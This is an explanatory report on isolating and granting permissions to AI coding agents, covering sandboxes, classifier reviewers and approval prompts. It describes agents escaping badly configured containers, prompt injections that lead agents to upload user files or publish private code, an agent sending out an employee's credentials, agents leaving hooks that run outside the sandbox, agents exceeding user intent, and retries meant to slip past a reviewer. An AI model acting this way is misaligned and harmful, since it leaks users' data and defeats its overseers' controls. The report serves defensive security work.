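### Five types of sandbox

Programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much access they give the agent's code to the kernel of the host, the computer they run on.

The lightest type of isolation uses restrictions built into the operating system, such as Seatbelt on macOS, and bubblewrap does a similar job on Linux. The agent's programs run as ordinary processes, but the kernel blocks requests that break the rules. A container, such as one made with Docker, gives programs their own view of the files, processes and network, but their system calls still go to the host's kernel.

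A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself, so few reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. The software that creates it, called a hypervisor, separates it from the host with help from the processor. A micro-virtual machine, or microVM, such as Firecracker, leaves out most of the imitated devices so that it starts quickly and contains less code that could have flaws.

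The figures in this table come from Anthropic's deployment guide, which does not describe how anyone measured them.

| Type | What it shares with the host | Cost | What a flaw exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and whatever files and addresses the rules allow | Very little slowdown and little setup | A kernel flaw can expose the whole host |
| Container | The kernel, and any folders the operator connects | Little slowdown but more setup | A kernel flaw or a configuration mistake can expose the whole host |
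| User-space kernel | A small part of the host's kernel | Almost none for pure computation, about 2 times slower for simple system calls, and up to 10 to 200 times slower for work that constantly opens and closes files | A flaw in the user-space kernel gives only limited access to the real one |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor and a few imitated devices | Starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 mebibytes of memory | A flaw in the guest's kernel stays inside, but a hypervisor flaw can expose the host |
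| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and more imitated devices | A complete operating system to start and maintain | The same as for a microVM, with more device code that could have flaws |

Speed matters less for agents than for most software. NVIDIA observes that virtualisation often adds little time compared with calls to the model. An extra 125 milliseconds at startup makes little difference to an agent that waits several seconds for each reply. The file overhead of a user-space kernel could matter more, because building software often means opening thousands of small files.

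A virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends on the hypervisor and the code for its virtual devices. Containers are a more pressing concern. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading models could reliably break out of badly configured ones, and *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) advises developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

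Stronger isolation also has drawbacks that performance figures don't measure. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Cowork, an agent for office work that first ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't run, even to explain the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Companies' security monitoring software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

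### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory and recommends six more.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Required | Prevents programs from sending data out or giving an outsider remote control |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | Protects startup files and programs that later run outside the sandbox |
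| Block writes to the agent's configuration files everywhere | Required | Protects hooks, skills and MCP settings, which often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides secrets and information about the computer |
| Put the whole development environment in the sandbox | Recommended | Covers hooks, MCP servers and file tools as well as shell commands |
| Use virtualisation to separate the kernels | Recommended | Keeps a kernel flaw from exposing the host |
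| Ask the user every time an action would break the limits | Recommended | Stops an attacker from reusing an earlier approval |
| Supply only the secrets a task needs | Recommended | Limits what an attacker gains by controlling the agent |
| Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Prevents secrets and code from accumulating |

NVIDIA would not let the agent change configuration files, even with a user's approval. Users would have to edit them by hand. The rule is strict because changing these files changes what the agent may do next time. They can hold lists of permitted commands, and some are inside the workspace, where the agent otherwise writes freely.

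NVIDIA arranges its file and network rules in tiers to keep interruptions rare. A company first lists critical files that stay blocked even if a user approves access. The agent can read and write in its workspace without asking, except for configuration files. An administrator adds specific exceptions, such as read access to one key. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves that action. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but it still relies on users to judge unexpected cases.

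The January list doesn't cover who may talk to the agent. NVIDIA's July article, published after six months of testing, identifies unrestricted access to the agent as the most common failure. The testers found agents that held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. The article ranks restricting access to the agent first among its recommended controls, ahead of the sandbox.

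The list is based on NVIDIA's experience, not a measured comparison. In July the testers reported that well-configured egress limits forced them to work through the agent instead of connecting to its machine directly, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. This is a good reason to have the limits, but it also means some attacks still worked.

### How Claude Code applies these controls

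Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox that uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap. It lets shell commands write only in the folder where the agent is working, and it sends their network traffic through a proxy that allows approved domains. When a command needs a new domain, the user can allow it once or permanently. The sandbox meets two of NVIDIA's three requirements for shell commands, although NVIDIA advises against permanent approvals. According to Anthropic, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent can work freely inside it.

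Claude Code's sandbox has looser defaults in other respects. As of May 2026, sandboxed commands could read almost the whole computer unless the user excluded particular folders. If the sandbox could not start, for example because a Linux package was missing, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it. The agent could also ask the user for permission to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. Administrators can change all three defaults, but anyone who doesn't know about them has less protection than they would expect from a sandbox.

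Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the host, and that this sandbox alone is not enough for unattended work. For that, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its "sandbox runtime", which applies the built-in sandbox's operating-system restrictions to the entire program.

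The sandbox runtime also blocks writes to several configuration files in the project's main folder. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, so the rule extends to projects the agent creates during the session. On Linux it lists the protected files once, at launch, so the rule doesn't cover projects the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic describes the runtime as a beta research preview.

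Anthropic isolates its other products differently depending on who uses them. Its chat service runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers and deletes the files after each session. Cowork's users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so its virtual machine doesn't depend on their judgement. The virtual machine can reach only the folders the user selects, and the user can make each one read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

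File and network limits also work when the user gives the bad instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to give Claude Code a task that included sending out the employee's credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the person the model was supposed to obey, so there was nothing unusual for it to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped this.

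### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

"Sandboxed" can describe anything from a read-only folder to a separate virtual machine. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by a developer known as georgebuilds, proposes a more precise description that divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each one from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for how finely an operator can adjust it. The taxonomy appeared in March 2026 and is still awaiting community review.

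The strength score depends on how a program inside the sandbox could bypass the limit. The full guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, illustrates each level with an example from network rules.

| Strength | Meaning | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Programs can connect anywhere |
| 1 | Cooperative | A setting asks programs to use a proxy, but they can ignore it |
| 2 | Enforced by separate software | The system sends all traffic to a proxy, which the operator can reconfigure |
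| 3 | Enforced by the kernel | The kernel refuses the connection, and nobody can relax the rule during the session |
| 4 | Structural | The sandbox has no network device |

A proxy that programs can bypass scores only 1, however sophisticated it is. This is probably the most useful distinction in the scale, because a list of product features wouldn't show whether programs have to use the proxy.

The next table gives georgebuilds's strength scores for three products. E2B is a cloud service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, and nono is a local sandbox.

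| Layer | Question | E2B | Claude Code | nono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Resource limits | How much memory, disk and processing can it use? | 4 | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Files | What can it read, write and delete? | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Network | What can it communicate with? | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Credentials | Which secrets are within its reach? | 1 | 1 | 3 |
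| Actions | Which operations can it perform? | Not addressed | 2 | 3 |
| Logging | What record does it leave? | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The taxonomy also sets thresholds for seven kinds of harm. Data theft counts as fully addressed only if the files, network and credentials layers all score at least 2. By that rule, nono fully addresses it, while E2B and Claude Code do so only in part because each scores 1 for credentials. E2B has the strongest isolation boundary of the three, but an agent inside it can read any secret the developer supplies as an environment variable. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, which gives a false sense of security.

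No product scored well on every layer, so georgebuilds suggests combining them and taking the higher score for each layer. For example, adding nono to Claude Code would raise the credentials score from 1 to 3. This is a reasonable way to look for gaps, but it assumes that neither product weakens the other, which isn't always true. Claude Code's own sandbox needs a special mode to run inside some Docker containers, and Anthropic warns that this mode considerably weakens the sandbox's security.

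The guide limits a layer's score to 1 if programs can bypass it, but it scores each product's strongest available configuration and only notes the default. That would explain how Claude Code can score 3 for compute isolation even though, by default, it can run commands outside its sandbox. A company therefore needs a score for its own settings. The taxonomy includes a program that an operator can run inside a sandbox to test each layer, but TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, points out that nearly all the published scores come from documentation.

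The column identifies two further gaps. No layer covers how to respond after a sandbox fails, such as by shutting the agent down or replacing its credentials. The logging score measures how complete and tamper-proof the records are, but not how quickly a person learns that something is wrong.

### An allowed service extends the agent's reach

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that operators deciding whether to allow a destination should consider what it can reach, in addition to the usual question of what data could leave through it. Suppose a sandbox can contact only an internal server that supplies software packages, and that server can contact the entire internet. An agent that takes control of the server, or gets it to forward a request, can use the server's internet connection. A package server gave the agents a way out in the July 2026 incident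 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The operator can examine this risk by drawing an arrow from each system to every system it can contact. The allowlist shows only the arrows that leave the sandbox. The agent's possible reach is every system you can get to by following arrows from the sandbox, in any number of steps. In the package server example, the allowlist has one entry, but the possible reach includes the whole internet.

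Taken literally, this rule would exclude almost every useful allowlist, because most services can contact others. GitLab's remedies restrict what each connection allows. A program that only downloads packages doesn't need the server's administrative functions, so the operator can block them. The server needs to contact only the sites that publish packages, so the operator can block the rest of the internet. The server's normal traffic consists of short connections and small downloads, which makes unusual activity easier to spot. GitLab also advises treating any service an untrusted program can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

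An allowed service can extend an agent's reach even if the service has no flaw. Cowork's network rules allowed access to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. The API also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account, and the rules didn't check which account a request used. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could lead the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, and now advises developers to assume that allowing a domain allows every function available there.

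In the GitHub case, a rule that permits github.com also permits the leak. Claude Code's built-in proxy filters traffic by destination name and does not decrypt it, so it cannot check which repository a request is for. An operator can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects each request, but the programs in the sandbox must trust that proxy's certificate. A token restricted to one repository may be simpler, provided the sandbox contains no other way to log in.

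Network restrictions should also cover connections to other agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* warns that on an undivided network, one compromised agent can reach all the others directly. It recommends dividing agents into zones by risk and limiting the connections between zones. A network rule can't establish which agent sent a message over a permitted connection, so each agent should also check the sender's identity before acting on a message.

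### Trusted programs may act on the agent's files

A sandbox can block every forbidden action and still fail if a program outside it later runs instructions from a file the agent wrote. After a developer's agent finishes, her editor opens the project, her version control software reads the project's settings, and her terminal may run the project's scripts. If the agent has changed a file that one of these programs treats as instructions, those instructions run outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions.

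Claude Code can be one of these programs. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with write access to certain configuration files can leave hooks or permission rules that take effect without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code. The sandbox runtime blocks writes to several of these files, but the user has to block others, and Anthropic recommends reviewing every writable location after an unattended run. For the same reason, NVIDIA's July article advises operators never to share a writable folder whose contents another program will later execute.

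Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, argues more broadly in a September 2026 column for SC Media that the security boundary should include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. His company's researchers had presented seven case studies of popular coding tools in which a restricted agent's interactions with trusted software outside the sandbox broke the intended boundary. Pillar Security has a commercial interest in such testing, but Anthropic and NVIDIA independently give similar warnings.

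A tester who follows this rule checks that the sandbox blocks forbidden writes. The tester then opens the finished project with the programs Dana uses and checks whether anything the agent left behind takes effect.

Blocking changes to configuration files cannot remove all the risk, because a coding agent's job is to write code that somebody will run. If Dana runs the tests on her own laptop, the agent's code runs with her permissions even if every configuration file is untouched. She could run the tests in another sandbox and have a colleague review the changes before they go into the product. She would then be relying on the review as well as the sandbox.

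### Why layers must fail independently

Designers combine several controls so that one can hold when another fails. How much this helps depends on whether the controls fail for the same reasons. Suppose each of two layers fails in 1 attack out of 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 attack in 10,000.

Now suppose half of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a kernel flaw that defeats both. The shared cause occurs in 0.005 of attacks, and each layer fails for its own reasons in another 0.005. Both layers then fail in about

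0.005 + (0.005 × 0.005) ≈ 0.005,

or 1 attack in 200. The second layer has reduced the failure rate only by half, instead of by a factor of 100. A third layer with the same weakness would leave it at about 1 in 200.

More generally, if each layer fails with probability p and a share s of those failures has a common cause, the probability that both fail is roughly

sp + ((1 − s)p)².

If two isolation layers each fail 1 time in 100, and 1% of those failures come from a shared cause, both layers fail together about 1 time in 5,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published such failure rates for agent sandboxes. An attacker can also look for the shared cause, so how often it occurs by accident may be a poor guide to the risk.

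It is easy to introduce a shared cause of failure between layers of isolation. If an operator runs Claude Code's shell sandbox inside an ordinary container, both layers depend on the host's kernel. Each can still protect against configuration mistakes in the other, but one kernel flaw may defeat both. Similarly, a single proxy often restricts destinations, adds credentials and records traffic. This is convenient, but an attacker who controls the proxy may be able to send data anywhere, use the credentials and alter the log.

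In the taxonomy, a layer that relies on the sandbox's outer boundary cannot be stronger than that boundary, because a program that escapes the sandbox also escapes the layer. But a credential proxy, a memory limit or a log outside the sandbox can keep working after an escape.

Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, only two of which operate outside the machine's kernel. An agent that gained full administrator rights inside the machine could disable the other four but not these two. Anthropic designed the system with this possibility in mind and kept the four inner mechanisms simple. It found that established components, such as the hypervisor and gVisor, had held up across its products, while its own network proxy had failed. An operator who adds a custom proxy to a well-tested virtual machine should therefore test the proxy hardest.

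## How should an agent get more access in the middle of a task?

An agent discovers part of what a task needs by doing it, so a narrow set of permissions chosen in advance will sometimes be too small. When Dana asks her coding agent to fix a failing build, nobody knows yet whether the fault is in the code, a setting or another repository. Software that predicts permissions also makes mistakes. In Noyan's tests, it left 23% of tasks without at least one permission they needed. Granting enough permissions for every likely cause would avoid these gaps, but it would give the agent more access than the task needs.

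The alternative is elevation, which means temporarily giving an agent more permissions than it normally has. The agent can request more access, but something outside it has to decide whether to grant it. That could be a person, another model, or software that puts a time limit and a price on each grant.

### Asking a person

In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user the proposed action and asks for approval before it changes a file or runs most commands. The user may know things that no rule covers, such as whether a colleague still needs an old code branch. But the user can sometimes tell very little about a command's effects from its text, as with the command that starts the project's tests.

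Users also get used to the prompts, and many seem to approve them by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads each one and always decides correctly will still approve 97%. The only way to measure carelessness is to look at how many harmful requests people approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't approve everything, but a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

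Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93% figure, although the testers were in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files.

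Developers describe similar habits in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

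Knowing about the risks didn't help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts. The developers were volunteers reporting on themselves, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

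### Asking less often

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, leaving 16 of every 100. The remaining prompts should deserve more attention. If 2 of the original 100 requests were dangerous and the sandbox eliminated prompts only for harmless ones, the dangerous share would rise from 2% to 12.5% (2 of 16).

Users also reduce the number of prompts by writing rules that let certain commands run without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, often one broad enough to permit almost anything. These rules make temporary extra access permanent. NVIDIA's advice to ask every time is practical only if the sandbox already permits most of the agent's ordinary work, since otherwise users would again get too many prompts.

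Better controls for users might help too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let each user set an agent's permissions and compared them with five commercial agents. It found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic proposals and the commercial products.

### Asking another model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether each action may run. It was optional when Anthropic described it in March 2026. By November it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

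Reading and searching files need no approval. Edits inside the project's folder don't either, because the user can review them later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reasons through the same information again and makes the final decision.

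The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This keeps the agent's arguments for its request, and any text a stranger planted in a tool result, from reaching the classifier directly. In the GitHub case, the classifier would receive the user's request for a summary and the call that publishes a pull request, but not the malicious issue. Since a later update, it also checks whether a pull request is going to a public or private repository. But it can't always determine where a value came from. If the agent asks to delete a particular job, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

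Codex's equivalent, auto-review, checks only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. The reviewer is a separate agent that receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results. It can also look up missing context without changing anything. This gives it more information than Claude Code's classifier has, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature changes the reviewer but doesn't grant permissions, because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

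*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. The reviewer approved 99% of the actions it reviewed, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users, which is another reason not to judge a reviewer by its approval rate.

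### How often model reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can mistakenly approve a dangerous action or refuse a harmless one. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rates for both errors. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks where it was clear what the user wanted but not how far the agent was allowed to go.

| Reviewer and date | Test | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions refused |
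|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Not reported | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, March | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | Not reported |
| Claude Code, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Claude Code, April | 253 actions in ambiguous tasks, tested by Ji and colleagues | 81.0% | 31.9% of those the classifier checked |
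| Claude Code, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Codex, April | Requests that users had approved | Not reported | 0.9% |
| Codex, April | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | Not reported |
| Codex, April | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | Not reported |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

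The 81% figure is high partly because 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. But the classifier still approved 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 it checked. Ji and colleagues designed the tasks to be ambiguous, so their result doesn't contradict the 17% figure, but it suggests that auto mode is weakest when the user's instructions are vague, as they often are.

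In the August experiment, auto mode refused 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers refused 143. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. An attentive expert might catch many more of the commands that auto mode misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

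Auto mode also did better in a comparison of real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and another model graded the harm.

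Tests of prompt injection need particular care because the agent's own model may resist an attack before any reviewer gets involved. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he believes that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code's users.

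The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more useful for judging a permission system. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with auto-review. The reviewer may not account for the whole drop, because auto-review also keeps the sandbox in place. OpenAI has since released a new version that may perform differently.

### Limits on a model reviewer

A model reviewer doesn't tire, but its decisions are still probabilistic. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could sometimes mislead auto-review into approving a command, and they don't expect such a system to provide deterministic guarantees. The reviewer also can't catch harm that the agent does without crossing a boundary.

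Repeated attempts make occasional errors more serious. In tests with attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic cut auto mode's miss rate from 12% to 7%. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of approval, an agent that made three attempts would get at least one through with probability

1 − 0.93³ ≈ 0.20,

and with 20 attempts the probability would be about 0.77. Claude Code therefore stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the session. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

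More information about an action's effects could also make the reviewer more accurate. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) first runs a command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of what it changed. In one test, a user asked an agent to deploy a project with a compiled tool. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, and the tool also overwrote a source file. With the report, the reviewer could see the overwritten file and block the command without deciphering the tool. The agent then copied the files itself. The typical report was under 1 kilobyte, and approval took about as long with it as without it. A person could use the same kind of report, but a trial run cannot safely reproduce the effects of some commands, such as sending an email.

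Enforced permissions still limit an agent, no matter who reviews its request for more access. If the agent's GitHub token covers only one repository, GitHub will still block it from reading another one after the request is approved. The agent needs a new credential, so whoever issues it can limit what it covers and how long it lasts.

### Just-in-time access

Companies already use just-in-time access for employees. An administrator who needs to repair a server might get the necessary permissions for an hour and then lose them automatically. An agent can work the same way. Parkinson and colleagues note that a GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub, can already get tokens that expire after one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

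An expiry time prevents Dana's agent from keeping write access after she has forgotten about the build. It doesn't stop the agent from requesting many permissions at once, or the same one again whenever it expires. It also gives the agent's planner no reason to choose a method that needs less access.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed adding a price to just-in-time access. They call the result elastic least privilege, because the agent's permissions expand when a task needs them and then shrink back. Their design adapts earlier proposals for people, including a 2004 report for the US intelligence community that would have charged employees tokens for risky access. It has five parts:

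- The baseline is what the agent holds all the time at no cost. In the GitHub example, it can read issues in two public repositories.
- The envelope is the most the agent can obtain without a change of policy by its owner. Here it includes reading and writing code in all 50 of the user's repositories, and opening pull requests.
- The ceiling forbids certain operations and combinations outright. One of these combinations comes from Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally.
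- A lease is the time limit on each grant, up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- The budget pays for each grant by the minute. It holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.

Each grant has a weight w that reflects its power. Reading counts 1, writing 3 and administering 9, where administering means changing settings or other people's permissions. The total price per minute is

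s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …), where s = 1/(1 − p).

Here p is the session's proximity to the ceiling, meaning the share of a forbidden combination that it already contains. With one of the three risky properties, p is 1/3 and the multiplier s is 1.5. With two, p is 2/3 and s is 3. Adding the third would make the price infinite, but the software refuses that request before calculating a price. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made other requests recently, so a burst of requests quickly raises the price.

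A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because the agent's context still holds what it read. This rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository after reading public issues. Such work can proceed only if the owner approves an exception or another trusted mechanism supplies cleaned-up content.

### Pricing the build repair

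Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in one of the public repositories. The session already has untrusted input because the agent can read public issues, so s is 1.5. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds a second risky property, which raises s to 3 for every permission the agent holds. Reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

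In the example, the agent reads the code for six minutes before it requests write access. The earlier request raises h for the new grant to about 1.22, so the price becomes 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later the agent pushes its fix and gives up both permissions. The whole job costs

(6 × 1.5) + (6 × 14) ≈ 93 units.

If the agent had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240 units. Giving them up after 12 minutes reduces this to 144, and waiting to request write access reduces it by another 51, to 93.

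Parkinson and colleagues also work through a prompt injection that leads the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before a ninth would exceed its budget, and the software then combines the agent's remaining requests into one question for the owner. When the agent tries to open a public pull request, the ceiling blocks it because the session already contains untrusted input and sensitive data. The ceiling prevents the leak in this example, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can hold and for how long. Because a leak can take seconds, Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the ceiling forbid irreversible actions or that a person approve each one.

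### Would an agent save its budget?

Nobody has tested elastic least privilege. The GitHub figures come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the design, and they warn against treating it as an empirical result.

If the components that issue and check credentials work as intended, the ceiling, leases and budget still limit the agent even when the model ignores the prices. The prices are meant to influence the planner, but whether they will is the most doubtful part of the scheme. Earlier schemes expected employees to save their budgets because overspending could trigger an audit. An agent doesn't fear audits and has no inherent reason to save. In the build example, an agent that started with a full budget of 600 units and followed the wasteful 20-minute plan would still have about 460 after refilling, so it could finish the task without economising.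 Training could reward lower spending, but an agent might then save units by doing the job badly.

One proposed experiment would compare agents that see no prices for access, agents told to use little access, agents that see prices, and agents that see prices and have an enforced budget. If seeing prices were enough to reduce unnecessary access, the method would be easy to adopt. If only the enforced budget reduced it, showing the prices would add little.

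An attacker can also interrupt legitimate work by misleading the agent into using up its budget. When a request exceeds the budget, it goes to the owner, who may approve extra units for that task. If the budget is too small, the owner will get frequent prompts again. Parkinson and colleagues propose grouping these requests and describing them with facts from the software that issues credentials, such as the original task and the repositories requested, instead of the agent's explanation. In the injection example, the owner would see one request to read 22 private repositories during a task to summarise public issues.

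## Why do agents still run with more access than they need?

Long before agents existed, companies gave people and programs more access than they used. Agents inherit this excess because they work through the same accounts, tokens and services. They can also add to it by choosing a powerful tool when they have a limited one that would do.

### Unused permissions in the cloud

Cloud identities, meaning people, programs or machines with accounts, use only 1% of the permissions they hold, according to Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. Microsoft drew on more than 500 risk assessments covering its own cloud, Amazon's and Google's. More than 60% of the identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and more than half were "super admins", which have every permission on every resource.

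Microsoft compared the permissions identities held with those they used, but did not assess which ones their jobs required. An unused permission may still be necessary. An engineer may need permission to restore a system after a disaster but go years without using it. Super admins also lower the percentage of permissions used, however active they are, because they hold so many. The clouds together offer more than 40,000 permissions, so an administrator who held them all and used 400 would be using only 1%.

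Microsoft sells software that finds and removes unused permissions, and it offers a risk assessment with a trial of that software, so the organisations it assessed may not be typical. Its software later found 209 million identities in customers' clouds, and Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the share of permissions used at 2%, up from 1% a year earlier. The rise could come from a different mix of customers. Both figures suggest that most cloud permissions go unused, but neither measures how many a company could safely remove.

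### A default that almost nobody changed

GitHub can run automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a repository. For example, a workflow might run tests whenever somebody proposes a change. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged because they could write to the repository as well as read it.

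A developer can set a workflow's permissions by adding a field to its file. Only about 900 of the workflows had this field, and 62% of those were read-only. The 99.8% are the workflows without the field. Koishybayev and colleagues assumed these had GitHub's default of read and write access, but did not check whether each one needed to write. Some probably did, because the researchers found the repositories by looking for activity from GitHub's automation account, which favours workflows that change something. The share with unnecessary access is therefore probably lower than 99.8%, though we can't tell from the study by how much.

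The figure is better evidence of how rarely developers change a default. GitHub could have chosen a stricter default, since GitLab's equivalent service did not let workflows change the code unless a developer set up a separate key for it.

In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called its old default too permissive and made read-only access the default for new organisations, but left existing organisations and repositories unchanged. In a post that June, GitHub (2023) acknowledged that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need. Switching an old workflow to read-only can break it, and in a complex workflow a developer can easily overlook a permission that one step requires.

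Developers who set permissions often set them too broadly. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that 36% of open-source projects that had limited their GitHub tokens still had overly permissive workflows. One reason was that the permissions didn't match what the workflow's components required. This is a vendor's figure, but it is consistent with GitHub's account of why setting permissions is difficult.

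### What MCP servers can do

An MCP server on a user's computer usually runs as an ordinary program, without the isolation and runtime permission checks that a phone's operating system applies to each app. A server run this way can use the files, network and other programs available to the user. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how many servers contain code that uses these resources.

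An automated search of the source code of 2,562 servers listed on MCP Market, a public directory, looked for calls to sensitive functions. It found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%) and system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 1,237 (48%). File functions appeared in 613 (24%), and functions that handle memory directly appeared in 25 (1%).

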